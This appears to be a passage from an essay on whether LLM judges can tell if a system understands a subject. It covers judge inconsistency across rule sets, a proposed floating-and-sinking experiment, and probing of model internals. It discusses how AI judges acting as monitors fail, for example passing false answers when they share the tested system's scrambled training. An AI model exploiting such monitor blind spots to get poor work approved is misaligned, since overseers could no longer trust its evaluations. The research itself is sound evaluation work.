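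In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57 rules.

The judges contradicted themselves on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and on 40% to 80% with all 57. Chance could produce some of this increase. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in just 1% of its separate checks, 57 checks would produce at least one false report in 44% of conversations. But random errors don't explain why the judges were nearly always more lenient when they saw the whole set. For each judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change.

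Liao and colleagues also had the judges give a verdict on every rule before the overall one. The overall verdict almost always followed from the rule verdicts, so the judges had read the individual rules differently rather than simply losing track. Judging rule by rule made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training one judge to be consistent helped, as did rewriting the rules.

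If the rules are meant to apply independently, a contradiction between verdicts means that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't establish which. Lawyers also read a rule in light of the rules around it, so the more lenient reading may sometimes be the better one. The contradiction also means that a judge's error rates measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

### Experiments that could decide the question

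Planting errors in answers tests whether a judge can find mistakes. To find out whether a judge that lacks understanding can detect the same lack in another system, an experimenter would have to control how much the judge and the system each understand. Floating and sinking would be a suitable subject, because anyone can settle a dispute about whether an object floats by putting it in a tank of liquid.

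The experimenter would first build systems that are bound to lack understanding of this subject. One could be a lookup table with 10,000 stored answers, which returns the answer to the most similar stored question. Another could be a keyword program like ELIZA. A third could be a language model trained on thousands of documents with scrambled densities, so that alcohol is lighter than water in one and heavier than mercury in the next. The scrambling has to be inconsistent because a model that learned one false set of densities might reason from it correctly, and would then understand floating but have its facts wrong.

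The known cases would also include competent systems, including a copy of the same language model trained on the same documents with correct densities. Another model would rewrite every system's answers in one style and at one length so that a judge couldn't recognise the keyword program by its clumsy sentences. People would check that the rewriting hadn't changed the content. Physicists would determine the true labels by giving the systems a long exam with many new questions.

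The experimenter would then vary the judge's knowledge by giving copies of one model extra training on correct documents, unrelated documents, or the same scrambled documents used to train the tested system. The prompt and everything else would stay the same. The final tests would use a kind of failure that nobody had included when developing the judge. These tests are necessary because a detector can be excellent at recognising familiar systems but weak on a much simpler one, as GPTZero's poor results on ELIZA show.

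A sceptic who agrees with Plato and an optimist would expect different results:

| Condition | The sceptic predicts | The optimist predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The judge lacks the physics, and all answers are equally fluent | Detection falls to about the level of guessing | Detection falls but stays well above guessing, because the judge can still notice contradictions |
| The judge and the tested system learned from the same scrambled documents | The judge passes false answers and fails competent systems | This happens with single answers, but much less when the judge can ask follow-up questions |
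| The judge has never met this kind of failure | Detection collapses, even for judges that did well before | Judges that know the subject lose little |

The number of systems tested matters as much as the number of answers. A thousand answers from one lookup table show only how the judge handles that table, so the experimenter would need several systems of each kind. Someone who thinks understanding is an inner grasp of meaning would still reject the physicists' labels.

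Existing studies have tried parts of this design. Krumdick and colleagues compared each judge's grading on questions it had answered correctly with its grading on questions it had got wrong, but the second group was probably harder in other ways too. Ghafouri's experiment came closer to varying the judge's knowledge alone, because it included both Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B, a version with extra medical training. MedGemma was worse at spotting clinical errors, scoring 0.73 against Gemma's 0.81, although the sceptic would expect it to be better. It also missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, which none of the other five judges did.

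That result counts against the sceptic's view but doesn't refute it. Medical training may have changed how readily the model raises an alarm, or made it worse at following instructions, and nobody first tested whether MedGemma knew more about these particular doses. A better experiment would measure what each copy knows before it judges. Singh and colleagues' results on newer models partially test the last row in the table, and they fall between the two predictions. The judges lost some of their accuracy, and the newer models' mistakes were not entirely new in kind.

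### Looking inside the tested system

All the methods so far judge a system by what it writes or does. A researcher can also look at the numbers that a language model computes as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from those numbers. If a probe can predict the liquid's density while the model works on the question about ice and alcohol, that alone doesn't show that the model uses the density, just as a student may not use a fact in her notebook to answer a question.

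The researcher can test that by replacing the numbers that encode the density of alcohol with those for water, then letting the model finish. If its answer changes from "sinks" to "floats", and similar swaps work for oil and mercury, the model was using density to decide. A lookup table that gave the same answers would have no encoded density to replace.

This is the best argument for internal evidence, which can separate two systems that give identical answers, like the stored table and Newton's formula for falling objects. Internal evidence may also reveal a weakness that no question has yet exposed. The outcome of the swap doesn't depend on whether an LLM judge is right about ice. Beckmann and Queloz, who think that language models have a form of understanding, rely on similar internal findings.

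One good objection is that the researcher has to decide what to look for, and she chose density because she already understands floating. A system that used another sound method might fail her test, as Kepler would fail a test for Newton's law. The findings may also be mixed. If Beckmann and Queloz are right that models run many mechanisms in parallel, a model might use density to answer for alcohol and a memorised phrase to answer for water, and it isn't obvious how much of each should count as understanding.

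Internal evidence also depends on behaviour. People regard a representation of density as a sign of understanding only because systems that use one can answer new questions correctly. Searle would go further and say that the numbers inside a program are only more symbols, so finding them can't show that the program understands what they mean.

If understanding is defined as an ability, internal evidence can still be useful even though it has to be checked against behaviour. A thermometer also had to be checked against other signs of fever before doctors could rely on it. Researchers could check internal evidence by taking pairs of systems with equal exam scores and predicting, from the internals alone, which one will do worse on new questions. An LLM judge would also predict which one will do worse, based on the systems' written answers. If the predictions from the internals were more accurate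 across many subjects, the internals would provide evidence of understanding that the judge had missed.
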